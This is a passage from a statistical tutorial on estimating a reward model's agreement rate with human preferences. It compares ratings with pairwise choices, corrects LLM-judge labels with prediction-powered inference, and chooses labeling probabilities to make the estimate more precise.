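where $V_k$ is the average variance of a single prompt's U-statistic. Direct choices on separate prompts still have variance $\theta(1-\theta)/m$.

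In the 72% example, direct choices always give a better estimate than ratings when each prompt has two or three ratings. With 18 ratings per prompt, the number of responses in DualEval, ratings are better only if the standard deviation of agreement rates across prompts is below about 7.6 points. The average rates of DualEval's four domains already have a standard deviation of about 6 points, and the rates for single prompts probably vary more. Direct choices are therefore the safer default when prompts are plentiful, even before considering label quality.

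### How reliable ratings are

All these comparisons assume that two ratings order a pair of responses as reliably as a direct choice does, but the available evidence mostly favors direct choices. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven online tasks, including judging product taglines and estimating people's ages, in which some participants gave numbers and others made comparisons. Orderings derived from the numbers had higher error rates in every task, by between 2 percentage points (taglines) and 29 (distances between cities). Giving numbers also took 1.4 to 3.6 times as long as making comparisons.

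People use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. Some raters gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, while others did so up to 81% of the time. If a generous rater grades one response and a strict rater grades another, the difference in their scores may reflect the raters more than the responses. Having the same person grade every response to a prompt avoids this problem, but all the ratings then depend on one person's judgment.

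Results for language-model responses are harder to interpret. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and direct choices for 500 pairs of responses. The two kinds of label matched on only 40.6% of pairs, with "equal" treated as a separate verdict. But much of the mismatch may be ordinary disagreement between people. If a pair counts as half a match when only one label is a tie, agreement rises to about 63%. That is almost the same as the 62.7% agreement, scored the same way, between one person's choices and the combined choices of three others.

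The label format affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues selected a language model's outputs using two reward models, one trained on choices and the other on ratings. When people compared the selected outputs directly with those of a reference model, the choice-trained reward model's win rate was 6 points higher. When people rated the outputs, the two results were within 1 point of each other.

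Less reliable ratings also change the quantity being estimated. The earlier reward model matches the majority on 85% of pairs and single raters' choices on 71%. If orderings from ratings match the majority on only 70% of pairs, compared with 80% for choices, the model's agreement with those orderings falls to 64%, again assuming independent mistakes. Collecting more ratings would narrow the interval around 64%. An evaluator who wants to use ratings as a cheaper substitute for choices should first collect both on some of the same pairs.

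### When every item has the same share

The normal approximation depends on the sum over items being larger than the remainder. If every item has the same $h_1$, then $\zeta_1 = 0$, the sum is zero, and only the remainder is left. Statisticians call such a kernel degenerate.

The padded responses would be an example if they made up half of the population instead of 17%. Every response would then agree with exactly half of the others, so the agreement rate would be 50%, $\zeta_1$ would be 0, and $\zeta_2$ would be 0.25. In a sample of 200, $U$ depends only on how many responses are padded. It is lowest, at 49.7%, when exactly 100 are padded, and it rises as the number moves away from 100 in either direction. About 70% of samples give an estimate slightly below the true rate, and the rest form a long tail above it.

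A normal distribution can't describe errors like these, however large the sample. In general, the errors of a degenerate order-two U-statistic approach a weighted sum of centered chi-square variables, as *Normal Approximation for U-Statistics with Cross-Sectional Dependence* (2024) explains. A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom is the square of a standard normal variable, and centering subtracts its mean. In this example there is just one:

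$$U - \tfrac{1}{2} \approx \frac{Z^2 - 1}{2(n-1)},$$

where $Z$ is standard normal.

The usual interval, based on $4\zeta_1/n$, also fails, covering the true rate in about 83% of samples instead of 95%. If exactly 100 of the 200 responses are padded, all the observed shares are identical, so the estimate of $\zeta_1$ is zero and the interval has no width and misses the true rate. Including the $\zeta_2$ term makes the interval wide enough, but the remaining misses are all on the same side.

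Exact degeneracy is unlikely in a real test because it requires a precise balance. With 40% padded responses instead of 50%, the sum over items would account for about 94% of the variance at 200 ratings. Small samples are a more common concern. Huang checks whether the estimated first-order part makes up at least half of the total variance. In the 200-rating example with 72% agreement, this part makes up 98%, but with five responses from the same population it would be just under half. Averaging such small groups over many independent prompts restores the normal approximation, because the prompts are then the independent units.

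An evaluator who doubts the normal approximation can instead use an inequality due to Hoeffding. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* gives it for a kernel between 0 and 1, where the probability of an error larger than $t$ is at most $2e^{-2\lfloor n/2 \rfloor t^2}$. With 200 ratings, the 95% interval extends 13.6 points on either side of the estimate, more than three times as far as the normal interval in the 72% example.

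Statisticians are also developing narrower alternatives. Kim and colleagues' estimator for two-item kernels uses unlabeled data and adapts to degeneracy. *Uniform inference for U-statistics of exchangeable arrays under degeneracy* (Le Minh, 2026) proposes a conservative procedure that doesn't require normally distributed errors. It applies to data arranged in rows and columns, such as responses and raters. Wang and colleagues limit their theory to non-degenerate kernels, and the best way to choose items for labeling in the degenerate case is still an open problem.

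## Adding predicted labels without adding their bias

Judge labels for the whole pool can narrow the interval that human labels give, but they can also bias the estimate. The evaluator can remove this bias by measuring it on the pairs that humans label.

### Correcting the judge on pairwise choices

Take a pool of $N$ pairs. As before, $A_i$ is 1 if the reward model and the rater pick the same response in pair $i$, and 0 if not. Let $\hat A_i$ be the predicted agreement, which is 1 if the reward model and the judge pick the same response. Pair $i$ goes to a human with known probability $\pi_i$, and $\xi_i$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

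$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat A_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\big(A_i - \hat A_i\big).$$

The first term is the judge-only estimate. The second term estimates the judge's average error from the human-labeled pairs. A pair with a one-in-twenty chance of selection has weight 20 because it represents twenty pairs in the pool. Statisticians call this estimator augmented inverse-probability weighting (AIPW).

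Suppose the judge agrees with the reward model on 62% of 10,000 pairs, and the evaluator sends a random 500 of them to human raters. On those 500, the humans agree with the reward model 74.4% of the time and the judge agrees with it 63% of the time. The judge's labels understate agreement by 11.4 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 pairs is 62 + 11.4 = 73.4%.

To see that the method is unbiased, hold the pool fixed, along with the label that each pair would get from a human. Only the selection is then random. Since $\xi_i$ equals 1 with probability $\pi_i$, the average value of $\xi_i/\pi_i$ is 1, and

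$$\mathrm{E}[\hat\theta] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat A_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(A_i - \hat A_i\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i.$$

The predictions cancel, leaving the true agreement rate of the pool. If the pool is a random sample from a population, the estimate is also right on average for the population.

The proof holds even if the judge is poor, but it requires that every pair have some chance of selection and that the evaluator know that chance. If raters skip the pairs they find difficult, the real probabilities differ from the planned ones and the bias returns. The predictions must also be fixed before the labels arrive. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference*, warn against training the predictor on the same labels that later correct it, since its errors on those labels will look too small. Choosing the judge's prompt by its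 performance on those labels carries the same risk. One remedy is cross-fitting, which splits the labels into groups and corrects each group's predictions with a predictor trained on the others.

The idea comes from survey sampling, where the equal-probability version is called the difference estimator. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, using predictions from any machine-learning system. Much of the work on language-model judges calls it prediction-powered inference, often shortened to PPI.

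### How much weight to give the judge

In the example, the human labels alone gave 74.4%, and the correction lowered this by one percentage point. The judge agreed with the reward model on 63% of the labeled pairs but 62% of the pool, which suggests that the sample happened to favor the reward model. Whether one point is the right adjustment depends on how closely the judge's labels match the human labels.

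A tuned version multiplies the predictions by a weight $\lambda$. If the evaluator draws exactly $n_b$ pairs with equal probability, it is

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar A_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\big(\bar{\hat A}_{\text{pool}} - \bar{\hat A}_{\text{labeled}}\big),$$

where the bars denote averages. Setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the estimate above. Any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased, because the term in parentheses is zero on average.

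Let $\sigma^2$ and $\hat\sigma^2$ be the variances of $A_i$ and $\hat A_i$, and $\rho$ their correlation. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_b} + \big(\lambda^2\hat\sigma^2 - 2\lambda\rho\sigma\hat\sigma\big)\Big(\frac{1}{n_b} - \frac{1}{N}\Big).$$

It is smallest at $\lambda = \rho\sigma/\hat\sigma$, the slope of a regression of true agreement on predicted agreement. At that value the variance is

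$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n_b}\Big[1 - \rho^2\Big(1 - \frac{n_b}{N}\Big)\Big].$$

With a pool of 10,000 pairs, 500 human labels, an agreement rate of 0.72 and a correlation of 0.6, $\sigma^2 = 0.72 \times 0.28 = 0.2016$, and human labels alone give a standard error of 0.0201. The factor in brackets is $1 - 0.36 \times 0.95 = 0.658$, which reduces the standard error to about 0.0163. The 95% interval shrinks from ±3.9 percentage points to ±3.2. Human labels alone would need $500/0.658 \approx 760$ labels to reach the same precision.

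At the prices Lambert gives, the 260 extra human labels would cost between 260 and 2,600 dollars, while 10,000 judge labels cost less than 100 dollars. A larger pool of judge labels would add little. Even with an unlimited supply, the 500 human labels would be only about as informative as 781, because the uncertainty about the judge's errors would remain.

The evaluator estimates $\lambda$ from the labeled pairs, which introduces a slight bias that becomes negligible as the number of labels grows. The tuned method is often called PPI++. Chen and colleagues show that no other standard large-sample method has a lower variance when the human and predicted labels are both binary and humans label a random sample.

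### When predictions help and when they hurt

A judge's accuracy doesn't determine the correlation. The table below uses the earlier example of a reward model that agrees with humans on 74% of pairs and a judge that agrees with them on 75%. It assumes 500 human labels from a pool of 10,000 and shows how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge.

| Mistakes of the judge and the reward model | Judge-only estimate | Average correction | Best λ | Worth in labels, λ = 1 | Worth in labels, best λ |
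|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 62% | +12 points | 0.41 | 412 | 620 |
| On the same pairs as far as possible | 99% | −25 points | 0.75 | 512 | 514 |
| Never on the same pair | 49% | +25 points | 0.51 | 512 | 736 |

The corrected estimate averages 74% in every row, but its precision varies widely. A judge that shares the reward model's mistakes adds almost no precision. The most useful judge in the table gives the lowest judge-only estimate because it makes mistakes only on pairs that the reward model gets right.

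The first row also shows that an unbiased estimate can be less precise than one that ignores the judge. With $\lambda = 1$, 500 labels give only the precision that 412 would give without the judge. Full weight helps only if the best $\lambda$ is above one half, a condition that Kim and colleagues derive for U-statistics and that also applies to simple averages. Wang and colleagues, whose estimator always gives the predictions full weight, saw this loss when they deliberately used a poor predictor on medical data. With equal labeling probabilities, their estimate from 76 labels was only as precise as one from 68 labels without predictions, and their estimate from 304 labels was only as precise as one from 283. Tuning $\lambda$ prevents such losses, apart from a small loss from having to estimate it.

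An accurate judge can still be useless. Suppose a judge sides with the reward model on 95% of pairs, whatever the human would choose. If the reward model's agreement rate is 72%, this judge matches the humans on about 70% of pairs, but its correlation $\rho$ with true agreement is zero. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this can happen at any judge accuracy from 50% up to, but not including, 100%. Evaluators should therefore compare judges by their estimated $\rho$ on labeled pairs as well as by their accuracy.

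Noise in the human labels also limits the correlation. In the earlier example, the reward model matched the majority on 85% of pairs, and single raters matched it on 80%, independently of the model. If a judge always named the majority's choice, its predicted agreement would have a correlation of only 0.47 with agreement measured against single raters, and 500 labels would give the precision of about 634. No judge could do better, because the rest of the variation is chance differences between raters. Even with a perfect judge, reaching $\rho = 0.6$ at 72% agreement would require raters who match the majority at least 85% of the time. The 760-label example is therefore optimistic for tasks on which people often disagree.

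Predictions can also be useful when their overall correlation with the true values is low. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) constructs a case in which predictions rise with the true value in one half of the data and fall as it rises in the other. The two halves cancel, so the best overall $\lambda$ is zero. Using the predictions in only one half reduces the variance by up to 16%. The estimate stays unbiased because the same filter applies to the labeled data and the pool. For a reward model, a simple version would be to estimate a separate $\lambda$ for coding, math and other domains, if each has enough labels.

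### Rated items

When people rate single responses, the evaluator has to correct an average over pairs of items. Let $\hat Y_i$ be the judge's prediction of the human rating $Y_i$, and $S_i$ the reward-model score. The predicted kernel $\hat h(i,j)$ is 1 if the predicted ratings and the scores put items $i$ and $j$ in the same order, and 0 otherwise. For a pool of $N$ items, Wang and colleagues' estimator is

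$$U_{\text{AIPW}} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\hat h(i,j) + \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\frac{\xi_i\,\xi_j}{\pi_i\,\pi_j}\big[h(i,j) - \hat h(i,j)\big].$$

The first term, called the plug-in average, covers every pair in the pool. The second uses only pairs in which both items have human ratings, since the evaluator can't compute the true kernel for the others. If the evaluator decides independently whether to send each item to a human, both items of a pair go with probability $\pi_i\pi_j$. The weight $\xi_i\xi_j/(\pi_i\pi_j)$ therefore averages 1, and the expected value for a fixed pool is

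$$\binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\hat h(i,j) + \big[h(i,j) - \hat h(i,j)\big]\Big) = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}h(i,j).$$

This is the U-statistic the evaluator would get if people rated the whole pool. It is unbiased for the population agreement rate if the items are i.i.d.

The five responses from the earlier example show the correction at work. The reward model reversed two of the ten pairs, A and B and D and E, so the true rate was 0.8. Suppose the judge makes one mistake: it agrees with the reward model that A is better than B. The plug-in average is then 0.9. If each item has a 60% chance of getting a human rating, A and B both get one with probability 0.36. When they do, the correction is $-1/(0.36 \times 10) = -0.278$ and the estimate is 0.622. Otherwise, the estimate stays at 0.9. The average is

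$$0.36 \times 0.622 + 0.64 \times 0.9 = 0.8.$$

Rotnitzky, Faraggi and Schisterman used this kind of estimator in 2006 for another average over pairs, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) of a medical test. The AUC is the probability that a patient with a disease scores higher than one without it. Doctors had confirmed the diagnosis for only some of the patients. The estimator is doubly robust, meaning it is accurate in large samples if either the model of who was checked or the model of who has the disease is correct. In a planned evaluation of a reward model, the evaluator sets the labeling probabilities, so the model of which items are labeled is correct by design.

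### Dividing by the summed weights

In the five-response example, the estimate is 0.622 whenever people rate both A and B, even if they also rate the other three. If they rate all five, the evaluator knows that the true rate is 0.8 but still reports 0.622. This happens because each labeled pair has weight $1/0.36 = 2.78$ to account for unlabeled pairs, even when none are left.

Wang and colleagues fix this by replacing the number of pairs in the correction with the sum of the weights:

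$$U_{\text{norm}} = \binom{N}{2}^{-1}\sum_{i<j}\hat h(i,j) + \frac{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}\big[h(i,j) - \hat h(i,j)\big]}{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\xi_i\,\xi_j}{\pi_i\,\pi_j}.$$

With all five items rated, the correction is now the average error over ten pairs, $-0.1$, and the estimate is 0.8. This is called the normalized estimator.

Normalizing also matters for larger samples. If each of 10,000 items has a 5% chance of selection, the number of human ratings varies around 500 with a standard deviation of about 22, or 4.4%. The number of labeled pairs, and therefore the summed weight, varies by about twice that percentage. With an average correction of 25 points, this alone would add an error of about 2 points to the unnormalized estimate. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the normalized estimate had a lower mean squared error at the labeling budgets they considered.

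The normalized estimator is a ratio of two random sums, so it can be biased, but the bias disappears as the sample grows. With equal labeling probabilities, it is unbiased as long as people rate at least two items, because the labeled pairs are then a fair sample of all pairs. It also handles a budget of exactly $n_b$ ratings. Selections are then not quite independent, which makes the product $\pi_i\pi_j$ slightly wrong, but with equal probabilities every labeled pair still has the same weight, so the error cancels. Its variance needs separate treatment, which comes with the confidence interval.

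### The self-prediction trap

Using the reward model's own scores as the predicted ratings can't improve the estimate, even though the model predicts human preferences and using its scores saves the cost of a judge.

If $\hat Y_i = S_i$ and no scores are tied, the predicted kernel for every pair is

$$\hat h(i,j) = \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i - S_j)^2 > 0\big] = 1.$$

The reward model always agrees with itself, so the plug-in average is 1. The normalized estimator becomes

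$$1 + \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,[h(i,j) - 1]}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,h(i,j)}{\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}},$$

which is the estimate from the human ratings alone. The pool no longer contributes anything, however large it is. The same happens with pairwise choices, where $\hat A_i = 1$ for every pair and the correction cancels the plug-in average.

Converting the reward-model scores to a 1-to-5 scale doesn't help, because any conversion that preserves their order gives the same kernel. Predicted ratings therefore have to come from a separate judge, which shouldn't see those scores. A judge trained on the same data as the reward model could still cause nearly the same problem by sharing most of its mistakes, as in the second row of the table.

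When the model being evaluated also supplies the predicted labels, the problem is easy to miss because the estimate remains valid. One of Wang and colleagues' experiments nearly had this problem. They measured how well GPT-3.5's labels of news articles as left, center or right matched the true order, and GPT-3.5 also supplied the predictions. The predicted kernel wasn't constant because, with only three categories, GPT-3.5 gave many pairs of articles the same label, so the predictions carried information about which pairs were tied. Reward-model scores are almost never tied, so an evaluator who copied this design would gain nothing from the plug-in term.

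### Probabilities instead of verdicts

When a judge only picks a winner, its output doesn't show whether the choice was close. If the judge instead gives a probability that a human would prefer each response, the evaluator can set $\hat A_i$ to the probability for the response the reward model prefers. The unbiasedness proof still holds because it doesn't require $\hat A_i$ to be 0 or 1.

Suppose a human would agree with the reward model with probability 0.90 on half the pairs and 0.54 on the other half, for an average of 0.72. A judge that estimated these probabilities correctly but could report only a verdict would predict agreement on every pair, and these constant predictions would be useless. If it reported the probabilities instead, $\rho^2$ would be $0.18^2/0.2016 = 0.16$, and 500 labels from a pool of 10,000 would be worth about 590.

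Dorner and colleagues saw the same effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, using its probabilities instead of its chosen answers consistently made the estimates more precise. The estimate is unbiased even if the probabilities are inaccurate, but if they are accurate, the best $\lambda$ is 1. If they are overconfident, the evaluator can use cross-fitting to fit a curve that converts them to observed agreement rates. Chen and colleagues show that such a curve can give more precise estimates than a single $\lambda$ when the relationship isn't linear.

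Probabilities also partly avoid the self-prediction problem, in which a reward model's own choices, used as predicted human labels, always predict agreement. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 2 implies an 88% chance that a human agrees with the reward model, and a gap of 0.2 implies 55%. These predictions require no extra labels and vary from pair to pair. They help to the extent that agreement actually rises with the score gap. A separate judge can still help identify which of the reward model's confident choices are wrong.

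For rated items, a hard kernel discards even more information. It gives a 0 or a 1 to a pair with predicted ratings of 3.1 and 3.0, just as it does to a pair with ratings of 5 and 1, even though the first comparison is close to 50-50. The evaluator can instead replace $\hat h(i,j)$ with a predicted probability for each pair, and the proof doesn't change.

Kim and colleagues correct the human-only U-statistic one item at a time instead. Their estimator, for $n_b$ rated items drawn at random from a pool of $N$, is

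$$U_f = U - \frac{2}{n_b}\sum_{i\ \text{rated}}f(i) + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(i),$$

where $U$ comes from the human ratings and $f(i)$ is a prediction based on the item's text and other known features. They prove that the best choice for $f(i)$ is the expected value of the first-order projection $h_1(i)$ given those features. In other words, $f$ should predict how often the reward model will order this response correctly against others, rather than how highly people will rate it. With the best $f$, the variance is approximately

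$$\frac{4\zeta_1}{n_b}\Big[1 - \rho_1^2\Big(1 - \frac{n_b}{N}\Big)\Big],$$

where $\rho_1$ is the correlation between $f$ and $h_1$. This has the same form as the savings formula for pairwise choices. In the earlier example with 200 ratings and $\zeta_1 = 0.02$, a pool of 10,000 and $\rho_1 = 0.6$ would reduce the standard error from 0.020 to 0.016, equivalent to about 309 ratings.

To first order, Wang and colleagues' estimator with equal labeling probabilities does the same thing, with $f(i)$ equal to the average of $\hat h(i,j)$ over the other items. Kim and colleagues' best choice of $f$ is therefore at least as precise in large samples. But the evaluator has to learn it by estimating $h_1$ for some rated items and fitting a regression, and Kim and colleagues caution that it may take many labels to see the benefit. Their alternative is to multiply any available prediction by a tuned weight,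 like $\lambda$. With a few hundred labels, it is probably safer to average an existing judge's predicted probabilities for each item and tune the weight.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical testing, uses human labels differently. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the judge sides with the reward model when the human does, and $q_0$ the probability that it sides against the reward model when the human does. If $p$ is the judge-only agreement rate, then

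$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

The evaluator estimates $q_0$ and $q_1$ from the human-labeled pairs and $p$ from the rest of the pool. In the example with unrelated mistakes, $q_0 = q_1 = 0.75$ and $p = 0.62$, which gives $(0.62 - 0.25)/0.5 = 0.74$.

This formula removes the bias but magnifies the noise, because dividing by $J = q_0 + q_1 - 1$ multiplies the standard error by $1/J$, which is 2 in this case. With 500 human labels from a pool of 10,000, the standard error is 4.0 points, compared with 2.0 for the human labels alone and 1.8 for the tuned estimate. Using 130 human labels and no judge would have given a smaller standard error. The correction wastes information because it uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, even though they also measure the agreement rate directly.

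Chen and colleagues prove that the Rogan–Gladen estimator has a higher variance than the untuned correction unless the judge is perfect. On their Arena votes, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen and 27 to 30 with the tuned method. The standard formula for a proportion gives intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human labels alone. The tuned method therefore offered no visible gain over the human labels alone with these judges, whose values of $J$ were between 0.14 and 0.46.

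Rogan–Gladen is attractive mainly because an evaluator could measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can fail. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, one judge had an estimated $J$ of 0.09 for one language model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In that case study, using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

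The same danger exists with reward models. The judge in the table matches humans on 75% of pairs in every case, but its $J$ is 0.50, 0.04 or 0.66, depending on how its mistakes overlap with the reward model's. The evaluator also has less need to reuse error rates, because a human's choice between two responses doesn't depend on the reward model. The same human labels can be used to test every reward model that scores those pairs.

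### A ceiling on the savings

Dorner and colleagues prove that when items are chosen at random for human labeling and predictions are binary, no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the tuned one with the best $\lambda$. The human labels are therefore worth at most $1/(1 - \rho^2)$ times their number, however large the pool. They also show that this multiple can't exceed 2 if the judge is no more accurate than the model under evaluation. For pairwise choices, this means the judge predicts human choices no better than the reward model does.

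A short argument explains the limit for a judge whose predictions correlate positively with true agreement. The judge is wrong about a pair exactly when $\hat A_i \ne A_i$, and the reward model is wrong when $A_i = 0$. If the judge is wrong at least as often, then

$$P(\hat A \ne A) \ge P(A = 0).$$

Both sides include the pairs on which the judge and the reward model make the same mistake. Removing these leaves

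$$P(A = 1, \hat A = 0) \ge P(A = 0, \hat A = 0).$$

So when the judge and the reward model disagree, the human sides with the reward model at least half the time. For binary variables, the squared correlation is the product of two differences:

$$\rho^2 = \big[P(A{=}1 \mid \hat A{=}1) - P(A{=}1 \mid \hat A{=}0)\big] \times \big[P(\hat A{=}1 \mid A{=}1) - P(\hat A{=}1 \mid A{=}0)\big].$$

The first difference is at most one half because the probability it subtracts is at least one half. The second is at most 1. So $\rho^2$ is at most one half, and adding predicted labels improves precision by at most as much as doubling the number of human labels would.

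The limit is tighter for a realistic reward model. If the judge is no more accurate than the reward model, both differences are largest when the two are equally accurate and the judge never agrees with the reward model against the human. The first difference is then one half and the second is $(2\theta - 1)/\theta$, so the largest possible multiple is $2\theta$, or 1.44 at 72% agreement. The 760-label example has a multiple of 1.52, so it requires a judge that predicts human choices better than the reward model does. Such a judge may be hard to find if the reward model was trained on millions of human choices. It is easier to find one that outperforms a weaker reward model, and the limit doesn't apply in that case.

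Dorner and colleagues prove a similar factor-of-two limit for judges that give probabilities. In their experiments, the gain exceeded a factor of two only when the judge was stronger than the model under evaluation. A specialized judge can exceed the limit if training makes it more accurate than the reward model. The proof also assumes that every pair has the same chance of being labeled by a human. Dividing the pool into groups and correcting each separately can help, but in their tests of the strongest models this rarely gained more than a factor of two over human labels sampled from the same groups.

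## Choosing which items or pairs to send to humans

If every pair has the same chance of going to a human, many of the labels will go to pairs that the judge already predicts well. Giving harder pairs a higher chance can make the estimate more precise with the same number of labels, without biasing it.

### The best labeling probabilities

Take pairwise choices first. Let $x$ stand for everything known about a pair before a human sees it, including the text, the reward-model scores and the judge's output. Let

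$$s(x) = \mathrm{E}\big[(A - \hat A)^2 \mid x\big]$$

be the mean squared prediction error for such pairs. If the evaluator decides independently whether to label each pair, the variance of the corrected estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big(\mathrm{Var}(A) - \mathrm{E}[s] + \mathrm{E}\Big[\frac{s}{\pi}\Big]\Big).$$

Only the last term depends on the labeling probabilities. The budget fixes their average at $b = n_b/N$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how small the last term can be:

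$$\big(\mathrm{E}\sqrt{s}\,\big)^2 = \Big(\mathrm{E}\Big[\sqrt{\tfrac{s}{\pi}}\cdot\sqrt{\pi}\Big]\Big)^2 \le \mathrm{E}\Big[\frac{s}{\pi}\Big]\,\mathrm{E}[\pi] = b\,\mathrm{E}\Big[\frac{s}{\pi}\Big].$$

The two sides are equal only when $\sqrt{s/\pi}$ is a constant multiple of $\sqrt{\pi}$, which means that $\pi$ is proportional to $\sqrt{s}$. The best rule is therefore

$$\pi(x) = b\,\frac{\sqrt{s(x)}}{\mathrm{E}\sqrt{s}}.$$

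The probability of sending a pair to a human should be proportional to the judge's root mean squared error on similar pairs. Zrnic and Candès derived this rule for averages of predicted labels in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) and noted that the same optimization problem appears in survey sampling.

When the pool is much larger than the budget, the variance is about $\mathrm{E}[s]/n_b$ with equal probabilities and $(\mathrm{E}\sqrt{s})^2/n_b$ with the best probabilities. The difference between $\mathrm{E}[s]$ and $(\mathrm{E}\sqrt{s})^2$ is the variance of $\sqrt{s}$, the judge's typical error on a pair. The gain from using the best probabilities therefore depends entirely on how much this error varies from pair to pair, and is zero if it is the same for every pair.

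The formula can give a probability above 1. Suppose a judge is 99.9% sure about 900 pairs and undecided about another 100, and the budget is 300 labels. The formula gives each undecided pair a probability of 1.9 and each of the others 0.12. If the evaluator only lowers the 1.9 to 1, they will collect about 209 labels. To use the whole budget, they have to set $\pi = \min(1, c\sqrt{s})$ and solve again for the constant $c$, which raises the probability for the other 900 pairs to 0.22. With the constant printed in Wang and colleagues' theorem, part of the budget goes unused in such cases, although one of their proofs has the correct constant.

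### Easy and hard pairs

Suppose 80% of pairs are easy, and humans agree with the reward model on 95% of them. They agree on 60% of the remaining 20%, which are hard, so the overall agreement rate is 88%. Suppose also that the judge predicts the correct probability of agreement $p$ for each pair. The mean squared error of its predictions is then $p(1-p)$, or 0.0475 for easy pairs and 0.24 for hard ones. The table compares several ways to allocate human labels when there are enough for 5% of a large pool.

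| Labeling rule | Easy pairs labeled | Hard pairs labeled | Variance per label | Worth of 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances, no judge | 5% | 5% | 0.106 | 500 |
| Equal chances, with judge | 5% | 5% | 0.086 | 614 |
| Proportional to √(p(1−p)), the best rule | 4.0% | 9.0% | 0.074 | 712 |
| Proportional to p(1−p) | 2.8% | 14.0% | 0.086 | 614 |
| Proportional to 1−p | 2.1% | 16.7% | 0.106 | 500 |

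(The variances leave out a term that depends on the size of the pool. At a 5% budget, it would add about 0.001 to each row that uses the judge.)

The best rule makes a pair's chance $\pi$ of going to a human proportional to the square root of its squared error $s$. Hard pairs have five times the squared error of easy ones, so they are only a little over twice as likely to be sent. Making $\pi$ proportional to $s$ itself, as in the fourth row, is no better than giving every pair an equal chance. This is true for any set of pairs, because the variance per label is then $\mathrm{E}[s]\cdot\mathrm{E}[s/s] = \mathrm{E}[s]$, the same as with equal chances.

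The last row uses the judge's own chance of being wrong, which is how Zrnic and Candès score uncertainty for binary labels. Used alone, this score makes the estimate as noisy as if there were no judge. They recommend mixing such a score with equal probabilities, and an even mix gives a variance of 0.076 per label, close to the best possible.

The gain may be smaller in real pools than in this example, because $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ changes slowly around $p = 0.5$. It is 0.50 at $p = 0.5$ and still 0.40 at $p = 0.8$, so a pair that people would split on evenly should get only a quarter more labels than one with 80% agreement. In the earlier example with half the pairs at 90% agreement and half at 54%, 500 labels from a pool of 10,000 were worth about 590 with equal probabilities. The best rule raises this to about 626.

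Still, choosing pairs well can exceed the earlier ceiling on savings, which assumed equal probabilities. Suppose the reward model's choice is always the judge's best guess, so that $p$ is never below one half. Then $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is at least $1-p$, its average is at least $1-\theta$, and human labels are worth at most

$$\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{(1-\theta)^2} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$$

times their number. At 72% agreement this is 2.57, compared with 1.44 for equal probabilities. Reaching it would take a pool made up of certainties and coin flips, with a judge that could tell them apart.

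### Rated items

For rated items, Wang and colleagues use the Hoeffding decomposition to reduce the problem to a sum over items. Let $h_1(Y_i)$ again be item $i$'s first-order projection, its expected share of pairs in agreement, and let $h_1^\mu(\hat Y_i)$ be the same share computed from predicted ratings. Both also depend on the item's reward score, which the notation leaves out. To first order, the variance has the same form as before, multiplied by four, with $h_1$ in place of $A$ and $h_1^\mu$ in place of $\hat A$. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument then gives

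$$\pi(x) \propto \sqrt{\mathrm{E}\big[(h_1(Y) - h_1^\mu(\hat Y))^2 \mid x\big]}.$$

The judge's error in the rating itself doesn't appear in this rule. Suppose people and a judge rate five responses from 0 to 100, and the reward model ranks them exactly as people do:

| Response | Human rating | Judge's rating | Rating error | True share of pairs in agreement | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
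| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 48 | 53 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| D | 52 | 52 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| E | 80 | 95 | 15 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The judge's largest error is on E, but E ranks first under both the judge's and the human's ratings, so replacing one with the other would not reorder any pair. The 5-point error on B moves it past C and D and reverses two pairs. A rule based on rating errors would send E to a human three times as often as B and would never send C or D. It could never correct the B–C pair, because the correction needs human ratings of both items. The projection rule gives B twice the probability it gives C or D.

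Wang and colleagues compared the two rules in a simulation that estimated the Gini index, the average difference between two values. Labeling by expected rating error was more efficient than labeling with equal probabilities but less efficient than the projection rule at every budget. The gap between the rules could be wider for reward models, because any error in a value changes the Gini index but only errors that change the order affect the agreement rate.

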